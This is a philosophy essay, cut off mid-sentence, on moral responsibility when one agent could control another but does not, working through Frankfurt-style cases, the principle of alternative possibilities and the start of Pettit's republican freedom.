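# Responsibility and freedom when one agent could control another but does not

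## Three ways of being able to control someone

People often have the power to decide what someone else will do but do not use it, as with parents and their children or employers and their staff. Such cases raise two questions in both moral philosophy and law: how far the person who held back is responsible for what the other went on to do, and whether the other acted freely and is himself responsible, given that he could have been stopped. Writers on omissions have mostly studied the first question and writers on free will the second, but answering one does not by itself answer the other.

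Suppose a mother standing in her garden sees her twelve-year-old son about to throw a stone at the neighbour's window. She is close enough to stop him but does nothing, and the window breaks. The mother is the controller, meaning the agent who has the power to determine or block what another agent does, whether or not she uses it. The son is the controllable agent, the one over whom she has that power. He does not know that she is watching. If he did, he might take her silence for permission, and she would then be influencing him in a way that has little to do with her power to stop him.

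This description leaves out what she would have done if he had chosen differently and whether she influenced the choice he made. There are three cases, depending on these details.

### One window, told three times

Start with a mother who would do nothing either way. Perhaps she is tired, or thinks that boys learn best from their own messes. If he throws the stone she will watch, and if he drops it and goes in for his tea she will watch that too. This is unused power: a power to control that the controller would not use whatever the other agent chose. It takes nothing away from what the boy can do. He can throw and he can refrain, exactly as he could on an afternoon when his mother was out. (If earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, perhaps nobody can ever do otherwise. But that is the general problem of determinism, and a mother standing in a garden makes it neither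 better nor worse.)

Now suppose that she has a long quarrel with the neighbour and wants the window broken. She would prefer the boy to do it unprompted, but she stands behind him, ready to seize his wrist and swing his arm if he wavers. He throws without wavering, for his own reasons, and she never moves. This is conditional readiness, in which the controller would step in if the other agent were about to choose otherwise, but never has to. A more ordinary mother is in the same position if she is ready to catch the boy's wrist to stop him throwing, but he puts the stone down by himself.

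Under conditional readiness, the boy cannot complete any other act, because the stone goes through the window whatever he decides. He can still decide otherwise and start to act on that decision before her hand closes on his wrist. He is like the man in an example of John Locke's, which the philosopher John Martin Fischer retells in *Precis of My Way* (2010). The man stays in a room because he wants to, not knowing that it is locked. Fischer points out that the man could not have left, but he could have decided to leave and tried the door.

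In 1969, Harry Frankfurt moved the intervention further back, into the brain. *Responsibility and Self-Expression* (Fischer 1999) gives a version in which a voter named Jones is deciding between Gore and Bush in the voting booth. A neurosurgeon named Black has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. The device monitors Jones and intervenes only if he is about to choose Bush, in which case it will stimulate his brain so that he chooses and votes for Gore. Jones chooses Gore unaided. The only thing about Jones that could have been different is an involuntary pattern of brain activity just before the choice, which Fischer calls a "flicker of freedom". Frankfurt concluded from such examples that a person can be responsible without having been able to do otherwise, and philosophers still disagree about whether he was right.

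In the remaining arrangement, exercised control, the controller in fact brings about what the other agent chooses or does. In the crudest case, the mother actually seizes the boy's wrist and swings it. The stone leaves his hand, but he has not thrown it, and he has made no choice that anyone could hold against him. The case is harder if she controls the choice itself. Suppose she has hypnotised him so that he looks at the window, feels like breaking it, thinks about it and throws. A bystander, and perhaps the boy himself, would take this for an ordinary decision. Yet the choice is not his own product, because she settled it before he began to think.

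He cannot do otherwise while the hypnosis holds, but he could not complete another act under conditional readiness either, so the absence of alternatives cannot be the whole difference between the two. Under hypnosis, the throw also has a different origin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt later said that his main aim had been to distinguish making an act unavoidable from bringing it about.

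Unused power and conditional readiness look the same to an observer. In both cases, a woman stands still while a boy throws a stone. The cases differ only in what she would have done had things gone differently, and much of the philosophical dispute is about whether a fact about something that never happened can make any difference to the boy's freedom.

### Responsibility, blame and cause

Someone is morally responsible for an act or outcome, in the sense used here, if they are related to it in such a way that they could deserve praise or blame for it. The word has other uses, which are easy to confuse in the window case. "She is responsible for her son" normally means that she has a duty to look after him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* calls this prospective responsibility and gives a parent's care for a child as an example. Having this duty does not settle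 whether she is to blame for the broken window, because a parent can fulfil it completely and still have a son who breaks windows.

Blameworthiness is narrower than moral responsibility, since blame is appropriate only for something wrong or bad. If the boy knocks a tin can off his own garden wall, he is responsible for knocking it off but not blameworthy. Philosophers also disagree about what being responsible amounts to. Fischer lists several accounts without choosing between them. On Peter Strawson's, a responsible person is a fitting target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. On another, she is someone of whom moral judgements can be true, as if recorded in a ledger under her name. On a third, others may legitimately ask her to explain herself. In practice, one of these can apply without another. For example, the neighbour may be entitled to ask the mother why she just stood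 there, and no longer resent her once he has heard the answer.

Causing something is neither necessary nor sufficient for deserving blame in the way people often assume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a young child who causes an outcome but is not yet an agent whom anyone can hold morally responsible. It also mentions a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect, where blame may be inappropriate. The boy plainly caused the breakage. Philosophers disagree about whether his mother's standing still was a cause of anything, and someone who thinks it was not may still think she deserves blame.

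Legal responsibility is distinct from both causal and moral responsibility. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in 1968 with a story about a sea captain, which Hippo Reads reprints. The captain blames winter storms for the loss of his ship, so the storms are "responsible" as a cause. A criminal court finds him responsible for negligence, and separate civil proceedings hold him responsible for the loss of life and property. Hart adds that the captain is morally responsible for many deaths, a further judgement that the courts did not make. Similarly, a legal system might make the mother pay for the window without asking whether she deserves blame. It might also impose no liability on a stranger who watched with pleasure.

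The boy's age also matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that responsible agency is probably a matter of degree, most obviously in children. A boy of twelve understands whose window it is and that he ought not to break it, so he is open to blame, though perhaps less than an adult would be. If he were three, the question of his responsibility would hardly arise.

### Control and self-determination

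To say that the boy "controls" the throw can mean two things, which Fischer separates with an example about driving. A driver wants to turn right and steers the car that way, though she could have steered it left. She has guidance control because she actually steers the car, and regulative control because she also had the power to steer it elsewhere. Now suppose the steering is faulty, without her knowledge, so that any attempt to go in another direction would still send the car to the right. She never makes such an attempt, and turns right just as she did with sound steering. Fischer concludes that she still has guidance control but has lost regulative control, or, in his shorthand, that she controls the car without having control *over* its movements.

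On Fischer's account, guidance control requires that an act come from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is the agent's own. A driver whose car swerves right because she sneezed has not guided it. The test of responsiveness is what the person would have done, deciding in the same way, if there had been good reason to act differently. The boy's way of deciding responds to reasons if, for instance, he would have lowered his arm on seeing someone asleep behind the glass. It must also be his own because a hypnotist or a brain-stimulating device could in principle install a process that responds to reasons. Fischer compares such cases to that of the victim of secret mind control in *The Manchurian Candidate*, whose practical reasoning is not his own.

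The boy has both kinds of control under unused power. He has guidance control under conditional readiness, but lacks regulative control over whether the stone flies. He has neither under exercised control by hypnosis, at least if one accepts the ownership condition. Fischer holds that guidance control is the only kind of control moral responsibility requires, and anyone who agrees will judge the boy the same way whether his mother is idle or ready to intervene. Someone who thinks responsibility requires regulative control, but wants to hold the boy responsible under conditional readiness, has to look for that control in the few alternatives he still has.

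Self-determination means that one's own deliberation and values settle one's conduct. Fischer quotes a childhood memory from the philosopher Keith Wyma that shows why the idea is hard to apply. At four, Wyma rode his bicycle without training wheels for the first time while his father ran alongside, hands resting lightly on him and ready to grip if he wobbled, which he did not. Afterwards he was jubilant but wondered whether he had really ridden on his own. As an adult, he concluded that he had, because he could have faltered enough for his father to steady him but did not.

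One might reach the same verdict more directly, because the boy did all the balancing. Or one might dispute it and say that nobody is fully self-determining while another person is in a position to take over, however gently. Political philosophers raise a related objection to what they call domination, and on their view the mother may be open to criticism even though she did nothing.

### What "could have stopped him" means

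So far, the mother's power has consisted only of being near and strong enough. But "she could have stopped him" can mean at least three things: that she had the physical power to stop him, that she had this power and knew it, or that she had a power she was entitled to use. People who disagree about her may only be interpreting the sentence differently.

People can believe they have a power that they lack. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, describes John, who sees a child struggling in the sea, thinks he could easily save it, and walks on because he cannot be bothered. Unknown to John, sharks between the beach and the child would have eaten him. Fischer concludes that John may be responsible for deciding not to try, and for not trying, but not for failing to save the child, since he could not have saved it. The equivalent in the garden is a mother who is sure that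 one shout would stop the boy, when he has headphones on and she is too far away to reach him. If Fischer is right, she may be responsible for not shouting, but not for failing to stop him.

A person can also have a power without knowing it. The boy might have dropped the stone at the sound of the kitchen door, while his mother, indoors, had no idea he was in the garden. She could have stopped him in the physical sense, but few would blame her for not doing so, for much the same reason that few blame a person who flips an innocent-looking switch.

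Whether someone is entitled to control another person depends on who the two people are and on the means used. A mother may take hold of her twelve-year-old's wrist. A passer-by who is just as strong and well informed might hesitate to do the same to someone else's child, and the mother might hesitate too if her son were thirty. Being entitled to hold his wrist does not entitle her to knock him down, though that would also stop him. A right to step in does not imply a duty to do so, so even on the strongest reading, "could have" does not imply "should have".

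Without some such narrowing, nearly everyone could be charged with having failed to prevent something. Bonicalzi and De Caro (2024), in *Agency without Action*, consider only omissions that people commit knowingly, and still find a vast number of bad things that anyone could help to prevent if she wanted to. She could offer emotional support to all her Facebook friends, or give more to charity after watching the news. Not doing so is a failure to help rather than a failure to control someone, but the mother's case raises the same difficulty. She knew she could stop the throw, but this does not yet distinguish her from all the other people who knowingly let things happen.

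### Two first reactions

Most people who hear the story are drawn to two thoughts. One is that she is responsible because she could have stopped it. She was the adult, she saw what was about to happen, and a word from her would have saved the window without burdening anyone. The neighbour will reasonably find this hard to dismiss.

The other is that the boy chose to throw the stone, so he is to blame. His mother did not throw it or ask him to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most people think individual choice or control is what justifies blame. Joel Feinberg bluntly stated a related principle when he wrote that "there can be no such thing as vicarious guilt". Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, quotes him and observes that the idea of being fully blameworthy for what another person freely does will strike many as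 either wildly implausible or trivial. It sounds implausible if it means that the boy's bad attitude makes his mother guilty. Any case against her has to rest on something of hers, such as what she knew, wanted, or failed to do.

How strong the thoughts "he chose it" and "she could have stopped it" seem depends on which mother one has in mind. If she hypnotised her son, the first loses most of its force and the second greatly understates her part. If she was waiting to seize his wrist, she looks worse than the idle mother, although both did the same thing that afternoon. With the idle mother, who left her power unused, both thoughts keep their full strength. They conflict only if responsibility for the window comes in a fixed amount, so that holding the mother responsible reduces her son's share, and some philosophers deny that it does.

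## When someone stands ready to step in but never has to

A mother waits behind her son, ready to swing his arm if he wavers, so the window will be broken whatever he decides. He breaks it himself, and she never touches him. If he is still to blame, then a person can be to blame for something he could not have avoided, which most philosophers writing before 1969 would have denied. They assumed that a person is morally responsible for an act only if she "could have done otherwise". Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, named this assumption the principle of alternate possibilities (most writers now say "alternative") and argued that it is false.

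The principle fits many ordinary excuses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), Kurt steals John's lunch in a cafeteria. We would normally blame him, but not if a bully forced him to do it, or if brainwashing or a neurological disorder left him unable to do anything else. The principle also implies that nobody is responsible for anything if the past and the laws of nature settle everything that people do, and if this means that nobody can ever do otherwise. Compatibilists, who think that people can be responsible even if determinism is true, traditionally replied that people in such a world could still, in some sense, have acted differently. If the principle is false, compatibilists no longer need to show this.

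### Three men under threat

Frankfurt starts with coercion because he thinks it accounts for much of the principle's plausibility. Hardly anyone blames a person for what he did under an irresistible threat. Such a person seems to have had no alternative, which can suggest that the lack of an alternative excuses him.

To test this, he imagines a man named Jones who decides to do something for his own reasons. Someone then threatens to punish Jones unless he does it, with a penalty so harsh that any reasonable person would give in, and Jones does it. In the garden example, the son is already drawing back his arm to throw the stone when a bigger boy leans over the fence and threatens to break the arm if he doesn't throw it. Whether Jones is responsible depends on what moved him, and there are three possibilities.

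Once Jones1 decides to do something, he does it regardless of the consequences. The threat has no effect on him, and would have had none if he had decided to do something else. He is fully responsible, but his case is not a counterexample to the principle, because a threat he would have ignored did not take away any of his alternatives.

Jones2 forgets that he had already made up his mind and acts only out of terror. Frankfurt does not hold him responsible for the act, though he may be responsible for his earlier decision.

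Jones3 takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it if he had not already decided. When he acts, though, only his original reasons move him. Frankfurt admits that in real life it would be very hard to tell such a man from one who acted out of fear, or out of both motives at once. But if we knew, Frankfurt thinks we would be right to judge Jones3 exactly as if we had never heard of the threat.

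Frankfurt is inclined to think, without much confidence, that Jones3 was not coerced, but his argument works either way. If Jones3 was not coerced, then coercion requires more than an irresistible threat, because the threat must also account for the act. If he was coerced, then some coerced people are responsible for what they do. In both cases, a threat excuses someone because it made him act, not because it removed his alternatives.

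A defender of the principle can object that Jones3 did have an alternative, because he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt changes the example instead of arguing the point.

### Black and the fourth Jones

A man named Black wants Jones4 to do a certain thing but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones4 is about to make up his mind. If it becomes clear that Jones4 is going to decide on something else, Black will make him decide to do what Black wants, and then make him do it. But Jones4 decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. The case of the neurosurgeon with the device in the voter's brain is a later version of this example.

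Frankfurt deliberately leaves Black's method open. It could be a terrible threat, a potion, hypnosis, or direct interference with the nerves. Anyone with a theory of what "could have done otherwise" means may specify what would take that ability away, and Black is ready to do it. Kaiserman, in *Alternative possibilities in context*, thinks later writers have missed how much this adds. He reads Frankfurt's paper as containing a recipe for making counterexamples. The recipe starts with any case in which a person's inability to do otherwise seems to excuse her, such as that of Ann, whose kleptomania drives her to steal Cecilia's bag. The case is then changed so that Ann decides to steal the bag because she wants it, while her kleptomania lies dormant and would have made her take it had she decided not to. In this version, she seems as guilty as any other thief.

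Ann's case has no villain, and Frankfurt's does not need one, since he says a machine or blind natural forces could take Black's place. Some philosophers think an all-knowing God could too. If God knew a billion years ago that Kurt would steal the lunch, perhaps Kurt could not have refrained, but God's knowledge did not make him steal it.

Cova, in *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual*, sets out the argument in numbered steps, which come to this:

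1. If Black were absent, Jones would be morally responsible for his decision.
2. Black does nothing, and Jones decides just as he would have decided without him, so Black's presence makes no difference to Jones's responsibility.
3. Therefore Jones is morally responsible for his decision with Black present.
4. With Black present, Jones could not have decided otherwise.
5. Therefore a person can be morally responsible for what he has done without having been able to do otherwise, and the principle of alternative possibilities is false.

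Frankfurt supports step 2 by imagining the story without Black. The same things would happen for the same reasons, so Black's presence does not help explain why Jones acted as he did or what he might have done in other circumstances. Frankfurt therefore sees no reason to give it any weight when judging Jones.

Frankfurt also explains why the principle looked so convincing. When somebody says "I couldn't help it", we take her to be telling us why she did it. If we found out that she had wanted to do it all along and had only learned afterwards that she had no choice, we would think the excuse dishonest. Frankfurt therefore proposes replacing the principle with one that excuses a person for an act if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. If the word "only" were left out, anyone who thinks that determinism removes alternatives could say that in a deterministic world everyone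 acts as they do because they could not do otherwise, and so excuse everyone. Under Frankfurt's version, a person who also did what he really wanted to do may still be responsible.

The example does not by itself settle the old dispute about determinism, because Black only stands by, whereas determinism, if it is true, is at work in every choice anyone actually makes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone can accept that barriers that never come into play do not excuse people and still think that determinism does. This hardly matters for the boy and his mother, since she is a barrier of that kind.

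### What Jones could still have done

Many critics attack step 4 by arguing that Jones did have an alternative. Frankfurt partly grants this, writing that what Jones does is not up to Jones, but that it is in a way up to Jones whether he does it on his own or because Black makes him. Margery Naylor used this point in 1984 to defend the principle. She argued that Jones is responsible because he could have avoided voting for the candidate on his own, even though Black would then have made him do it.

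John Martin Fischer objects that such an alternative, a "flicker of freedom", is too slight to be the basis of responsibility. Had things gone the other way, Black's device would have fired and Jones would have "chosen" only as a puppet does, without doing anything himself. It is hard to see how the possibility of becoming a puppet could make him responsible for what he does when he is not one. In philosophers' terms, an alternative has to be *robust*, meaning significant enough to help explain why the person is responsible.

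The strength of the agent's alternative depends on when the controller would act. The mother's son has time to change his mind before she seizes his wrist. If he had changed it, he would have had a good answer for the neighbour, even though the window would still have been broken. That alternative is more than a flicker, so someone who wants to refute the principle needs a controller like Black, who can act before Jones has decided anything.

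Some defenders of the principle reply that the flicker need not be something Jones could do, as long as it shows that nothing determined his choice. Others say that even under Black's control Jones would have refrained from making the particular choice he actually made, and that refraining is a kind of doing. Robinson (2019), in *Robust Flickers of Freedom*, argues that Jones is directly responsible for deciding *on his own*. He may also be responsible for the decision itself, but only because he is responsible for having made it unforced. Since he could have avoided deciding on his own, the principle still holds.

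Cyr replies in *The Robustness Requirement on Alternative Possibilities* that this alternative is not robust either, once we look more closely at what Jones would be omitting. The alternative is certainly odd. Jones has never heard of Black, so he cannot set out to leave the decision to Black's device, or weigh that against making it himself. He can only lean towards the other candidate, and the device then makes the decision.

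Stockdale (2022), in *Moral Responsibility, Alternative Possibilities, and Acting on One's Own*, tries to construct a case in which the agent could not even have avoided deciding on his own. The agent takes Black's role himself. A forgetful husband sets up a process in his own brain that will make him decide that evening to take his wife out to dinner, unless he decides to without its help. He forgets about the process, remembers the anniversary and makes the decision unaided. If he hadn't, the process would have produced the decision. Stockdale counts that as deciding on his own too, because the husband installed the process himself and nobody else was involved.

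This seems to stretch the phrase "on his own" too far. Suppose the son, afraid of losing his nerve, asks a friend to grab his arm and swing it if he hesitates. He hesitates and tries to back out, and the friend swings it. The son arranged on his own to have his arm swung, but he did not throw the stone on his own. The same would be true if he had built a machine to swing it. Robinson had already argued that nobody can force a person to do something unforced. If "on his own" is understood this way, no backup can remove the alternative, and the dispute returns to whether that alternative matters.

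Robinson's version keeps the principle true but gives an odd account of what we blame people for. The neighbour is angry that the boy broke her window, and she would be surprised to hear that she was really angry about his doing it unassisted. But if someone asked why she blames him, she would say "nobody made him do it". Both sides agree that what matters is that Jones acted unforced. They disagree about whether this matters because he could have avoided it. Frankfurt's supporters have the simpler explanation, since they need only point to how the decision came about.

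### How Black knows

Black has to know when to step in. Frankfurt suggests in a footnote that Jones's face has always twitched when he was about to decide one way and never when he was about to decide the other. Robert Kane in 1985 and David Widerker in 1995 turned this detail into a dilemma. Either the sign Black relies on determines what Jones will decide, or it does not.

Suppose the sign does settle Jones's decision, so that once his face has stayed still, for example, the decision is bound to follow. Then a libertarian, meaning someone who thinks people act freely and responsibly only if earlier events do not settle their choices, will deny that Jones is responsible. Step 1 of the argument can no longer be taken for granted, because the sign would have settled what Jones was going to do even without Black.

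Now suppose the sign is only a good guide to what Jones will decide. His face stays still, so Black does not step in, but Jones can still decide the other way. Nobody would stop him, so he could have done otherwise in the fullest sense, and step 4 is false. If Kane and Widerker are right, no way of filling in the story makes Jones both clearly responsible and clearly without alternatives.

Frankfurt's footnote suggests a partial answer. He says that any decision has earlier and later phases, and that the earlier phase can lead to the later one even if nothing before the earlier phase determined it. Jones's life as a whole would then not be deterministic. This would not satisfy a libertarian who thinks the decision itself must be open until Jones makes it, and an involuntary twitch is unlikely to be the source of his freedom.

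Fischer prefers to accept that the sign determines the choice, and he does not assume that Jones is responsible. He argues that if Jones is not responsible, that is because of whatever determined his choice, not because of Black, who had no contact with him. Yet Black's readiness would have been enough to remove Jones's alternatives. Fischer takes this to show that lacking alternatives does not in itself excuse anyone. A libertarian may well feel that he has changed the subject, since the original example was supposed to show her a man she would agree to blame.

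Derk Pereboom and others have instead looked for examples without any determining sign. In Pereboom's example, Joe is thinking of claiming a tax deduction that he knows is illegal. Given his psychology, he could decide against it only if a moral reason struck him with a certain force. Nothing determines whether one will, and he might still cheat if it did. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would detect the moral reason and make him choose to cheat. No such reason occurs to him, and he cheats. Joe would need the moral reason in order to choose honestly, so the device could always intervene before an honest choice. Yet nothing that actually happens determines that he will cheat, because the moral reason could have occurred to him at any moment until he decided.

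Joe still has an alternative, since the moral reason might have occurred to him, and perhaps he could have tried to think about right and wrong. How much this alternative matters again depends on how robust it is. Trying would have set off the device, and he would have cheated anyway. But he would seem less blameworthy if he had at least tried to consider what was right.

Alfred Mele and David Robb remove the sign. In their example, Black has started a process in Jones's brain that will cause him to make a particular decision at a set moment, unless he makes it on his own at that moment. The process runs alongside his own thinking without affecting it, and does not depend on any prediction. Jones does decide on his own, and nothing had determined that he would. To ensure that he cannot decide otherwise at that moment, Mele and Robb have to add that Black's process has neutralised the events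 in the brain that would have amounted to a different decision. David Hunt similarly describes a brain in which something has blocked every path except the one Jones's thinking happens to take.

Critics ask how this differs from determinism. If a brain is arranged so that it can produce only one decision, the arrangement seems to determine that decision. Defenders must answer that Jones's thinking never runs into the blocks and would have gone the same way without them. This is true, but Frankfurt said the same about Black. Readers who found that persuasive will accept the blocked paths too, while those who think responsibility requires a real choice between two paths will say that Jones no longer had one. These later examples do answer Kane and Widerker's complaint that Black must rely on a sign, but they are unlikely to change anyone's mind about whether responsibility requires such a choice.

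### Fault and advice

In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, Peter van Inwagen (2025) argues that responsibility requires alternatives whether or not Frankfurt's examples succeed. His own requirement is looser than the principle. He holds that a person is morally responsible for what he has done only if, on *some* occasion, he was able to act otherwise than he did.

He needs the looser version because the principle, taken strictly, fails even in cases without Black. An ambulance driver hears the address 778 Dowling Street but races to 78 Downing Street, and the patient dies. The driver had taken so much methamphetamine that he could not have remembered an unfamiliar address for more than two minutes. By then he could not have driven to the right place, yet he is surely responsible, because he took the drug voluntarily and knew how it affected him. Most defenders of the principle accept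 this kind of exception and trace the driver's responsibility to an earlier time when he had a choice.

In van Inwagen's example, Henry promised to feed a cat while its owner was away, but he spent a week with the President at Camp David instead, and the cat starved. Van Inwagen argues that if the death is Henry's fault, there is something Henry should have done but didn't, such as staying to feed the cat. If Henry had asked someone what to do, "stay and feed the cat" would then have been the right answer. But it makes no sense to advise a person to do what he is unable to do, such as recommending the best restaurant in France for dinner tonight to someone who is nowhere near it and has two hundred dollars. So if the death was Henry's fault, he must have been able to act otherwise.

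Van Inwagen then brings in his own version of Black. Nellie the Nefarious Neurosurgeon wants Henry at Camp David and will reverse his decision if he decides to stay home. He never wavers, so she never intervenes. Van Inwagen does not think her presence shows that "stay and feed the cat" can be the right advice for a man who is unable to do it. In his view, an adviser who knew all about Nellie could not rightly tell Henry to stay, because her presence has changed what Henry should do, and the link between "should" and "able" holds.

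A supporter of Frankfurt can reply that advice and blame serve different purposes. Advice helps someone choose among the courses open to him, so it is no use recommending one that is closed. Blame concerns why someone acted as he did, and Henry left a cat to starve because he preferred a week with the President. If that is enough for fault, the first step of van Inwagen's argument is mistaken, and a person can be at fault even when there is nothing else that, all things considered, he should have done. Several philosophers reject that step, but it is hard to give up because an accused person who asks "What would you have had me do?" seems entitled to an answer. Widerker uses that question to defend the principle.

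The details of the example also soften its conclusion. Nellie can only reverse a decision Henry has already made, so he could at least have decided to stay, and a cat owner might fairly say he should have. His position is like that of the boy whose mother can grab his wrist only after he has changed his mind. Henry therefore easily meets van Inwagen's requirement that he was able to act otherwise on some occasion, even with Nellie standing by. The requirement would excuse only a person who had never been able to act otherwise, and Nellie's presence on a single afternoon does not make Henry such a person.

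Reasoning from what a person should have done also applies only to blame. Suppose the mother is ready to catch her son's wrist if he throws, but he puts the stone down because he remembers that the neighbour has been ill. He did what he should have done, so the question of whether "should" requires the ability to do something else does not arise. Most people would give him credit for putting the stone down, even though he could not have sent it through the window.

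### Finks, masks and abilities

So far both sides have mostly assumed that Black removes Jones's ability to decide otherwise, but some philosophers deny this. Their argument begins with the dispositions of ordinary objects, meaning how they tend to behave under certain conditions.

A thin wine glass is fragile, meaning that it is disposed to break when struck. Suppose that a sorcerer is fond of the glass and will instantly make it as tough as steel if anyone strikes it. Until then, it is no different from an ordinary glass. It still seems right to call it fragile, even though it would survive a blow. Philosophers say that the sorcerer *finks* its fragility, because the blow that would normally bring out the disposition would also remove it. If he instead left the glass brittle and cushioned the blow at the last moment, he would *mask* its fragility, because the glass would stay fragile throughout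 but not break. Cova mentions a fragile cup that someone has enchanted never to break. In his view, the cup remains fragile but can no longer break.

Jones may be able to decide for the other candidate even though Black would stop him if he were inclined to, just as the glass was fragile even though it would not have broken if struck. Kadri Vihvelin and several other philosophers conclude that Jones keeps the ability to decide otherwise, because Black has done nothing to him and an ability does not disappear when someone is waiting to interfere with its use. On this view, step 4 is false, and Jones is responsible in the way the principle requires.

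The usual reply distinguishes two senses of "can". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tim, who is stranded in the wilderness miles from any car. He can drive in the sense that he still has the skill, but he cannot in the sense that he has no car to drive. Vihvelin and her allies show that Jones can decide otherwise in the first sense. But people who said that responsibility requires alternatives probably never meant only that. A man tied to a chair can walk in this sense, because the ropes have not affected his legs, but nobody would blame him for staying in the chair. If this is the sense that matters for responsibility, the principle no longer explains why we excuse him, and it loses much of its point.

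In *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*, Neil Levy asks whether a person who stands ready to help but never does can *add* to what someone else is able to do. Levy calls such a person a Frankfurt enabler. In his best-known example, Jillian sees a child drowning. She swims well, but her phobia of deep water is stronger than she realises and would overcome her if she went in. Unknown to her, a kindly neurosurgeon has put a chip in her brain and will use it to calm her fear if she decides to attempt the rescue. She does not attempt it, and the child drowns.

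Jillian is responsible for the child's death because she could have saved the child, but she had that ability only because the neurosurgeon stood ready to help. Without him, it would be wrong to hold her responsible for the death, though she would still deserve blame for not trying. On Levy's account, he gave her an ability on which her responsibility depends, even though he did nothing. If someone who never steps in can give a person such an ability, someone who never steps in might also take one away, so we cannot simply assume, as step 2 does, that Black makes no difference. Levy thinks we make this assumption because we wrongly suppose that a person's abilities depend only on what is inside her.

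Cova has two answers. One is that the neurosurgeon makes it possible for Jillian to save the child without giving her the ability to do so. Similarly, if she were carrying a potion that suppresses phobias, a rescue would be possible, but she would not be able to save the child until she drank it. This possibility matters because Jillian is to blame for an omission. Whether she failed to save the child, or only failed to try, depends on whether a rescue was possible, while what Jones did in the voting booth depends only on what actually happened there. So a bystander can change what Jillian is responsible for, and this gives us no reason to suspect that Black does the same to Jones.

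Cova's other answer is to drop step 2. Frankfurt compares Jones with a man nobody is watching, but we can also judge Jones responsible without the comparison, as most participants in experiments do. Since Jones is responsible but could not have done otherwise, the principle is false. Levy's cases do not affect this shorter argument. Levy also cannot easily dismiss it by saying our reactions to such strange stories are unreliable, because he relies on our reaction to Jillian's story, which is just as strange.

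The shorter argument sets one intuition against another. Many people find it obvious that Jones is responsible, but many have also found the principle obvious. Cova admits this and relies on Frankfurt's explanation of why the principle seems true even though it isn't, which is that we hear "I couldn't help it" as "that is why I did it". If that explanation is right, we should trust the intuition about Jones over the principle. Levy has given a good reason not to treat step 2 as self-evident, but he has not shown that Black takes away anything Jones needs to be responsible.

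### What we hold fixed

A related defence of the principle depends on the word "could". When people say that Tom can't speak French, they may mean that he never learned it, that the rules forbid it, or that he has a gag in his mouth. On a standard account of such words, saying that something can happen means that it is compatible with certain facts, and the conversation determines which facts. Jones could not have decided otherwise if we hold fixed that Black is watching, but he could have if we leave Black out of account. A defender of the principle may then say that only the second way of speaking matters for responsibility.

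Kaiserman once had some sympathy for this idea but now argues that it fails, because it is hard to find a rule about what to hold fixed that excuses Ann when her kleptomania makes her steal but does not excuse Jones. Christian List has proposed holding fixed the laws of nature and the person's state of mind just before the act. Under this rule, Jones could have decided otherwise, because Black is not part of his mind. But Ann could have too, because nothing in her state of mind rules out that somebody might have rushed up and cured her before she reached for the bag. We could add that no such cure was in fact at hand, but then we would be holding Ann's surroundings fixed while ignoring Jones's. And if the kleptomania is merely dormant and Ann steals for reasons of her own, the backup is inside her, and we still want to ignore it.

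Kaiserman thinks the only rule that gives the right answers is one under which we ignore whatever played no part in causing the act. Joseph Campbell has proposed such a rule, and it may even make the principle true. But to apply it we must first ask what caused the act, which is what Frankfurt said we should ask. Kaiserman compares this to the claim that a person is a bachelor only if he can walk on Mars, where "can" has a special meaning that depends on whether he is an unmarried man. The claim is true, but it does nothing to explain what it is to be a bachelor.

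This is a strong objection to using the principle to *explain* responsibility, but it is less of a problem for someone who only wants to describe how people talk. A neighbour who tells the boy "you could have put it down" is not mistaken just because she overlooked the woman standing behind him. She probably means that he knew how to put it down and that nothing in him prevented it. Some philosophers would restrict the principle to ordinary circumstances, where nobody is waiting to step in and whatever leaves a person without alternatives is nearly always what made him act. Within those limits it is a useful rule of thumb.

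### When the power would never be used

These disputes do not apply to the boy whose mother would have done nothing either way. Frankfurt's argument needs someone who would have stepped in, and she would not have, so step 4 is false of her son. She has no sign to watch for, there is no device to fire, and nothing finks or masks his ability. Similarly, a sorcerer who has no intention of casting a spell does not protect a glass.

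So people who disagree about whether Jones is responsible can agree that this boy is. Those who accept the principle of alternative possibilities will say that he had an alternative and did not take it, while those who reject it will say that he is responsible because he threw the stone for his own reasons. "Put it down" would have been good advice by van Inwagen's test, because the boy was able to follow it.

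The two mothers may be equally strong and stand equally close. The boy with the vengeful mother has no alternatives because she would act if he changed his mind, and her power to control him would not be enough by itself to remove them. A mother who has not settled what she would do falls somewhere between the two, and whether her son could have left the window unbroken may depend on her mood. But if she would certainly leave him alone whatever he chose, her power gives him no excuse, regardless of the arguments about Frankfurt's examples.

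## Whether living under another's unused power is unfreedom

If the mother in the garden would do nothing no matter what her son chose, her power doesn't excuse him for breaking the window. Yet some political philosophers think that people can lose their freedom just by living under such power. They mostly have adults in mind, such as an employee whose boss could sack her for her opinions but doesn't mind them, or a wife whose husband has legal authority over her that he never uses.

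The republican view of freedom, named after the Roman republic and not any modern party, holds that people living under another's unused power are unfree. Its defenders can still hold such people responsible for what they do, because the view concerns social or political freedom. Philip Pettit, its best-known defender, separates this from free will at the outset of *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024).

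### The kindly master

Suppose a slave has a kindly owner who never interferes with him, letting him say what he likes, choose his own company and spend his days as he pleases. Pettit takes the slave to be unfree, and most people would agree. So a person can be unfree without being interfered with, and freedom must be something other than the absence of interference.

Pettit aims this argument at Isaiah Berlin, who compared freedom to having open doors. Thomas Hobbes had held that an obstacle makes a man unfree only if it stops him from doing what he wants. Berlin noticed that on this view a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison, so he required every door to be open, including those nobody wants to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper. If someone can shut the doors whenever he likes, people go through them only with his permission. Pettit calls this standby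 control.

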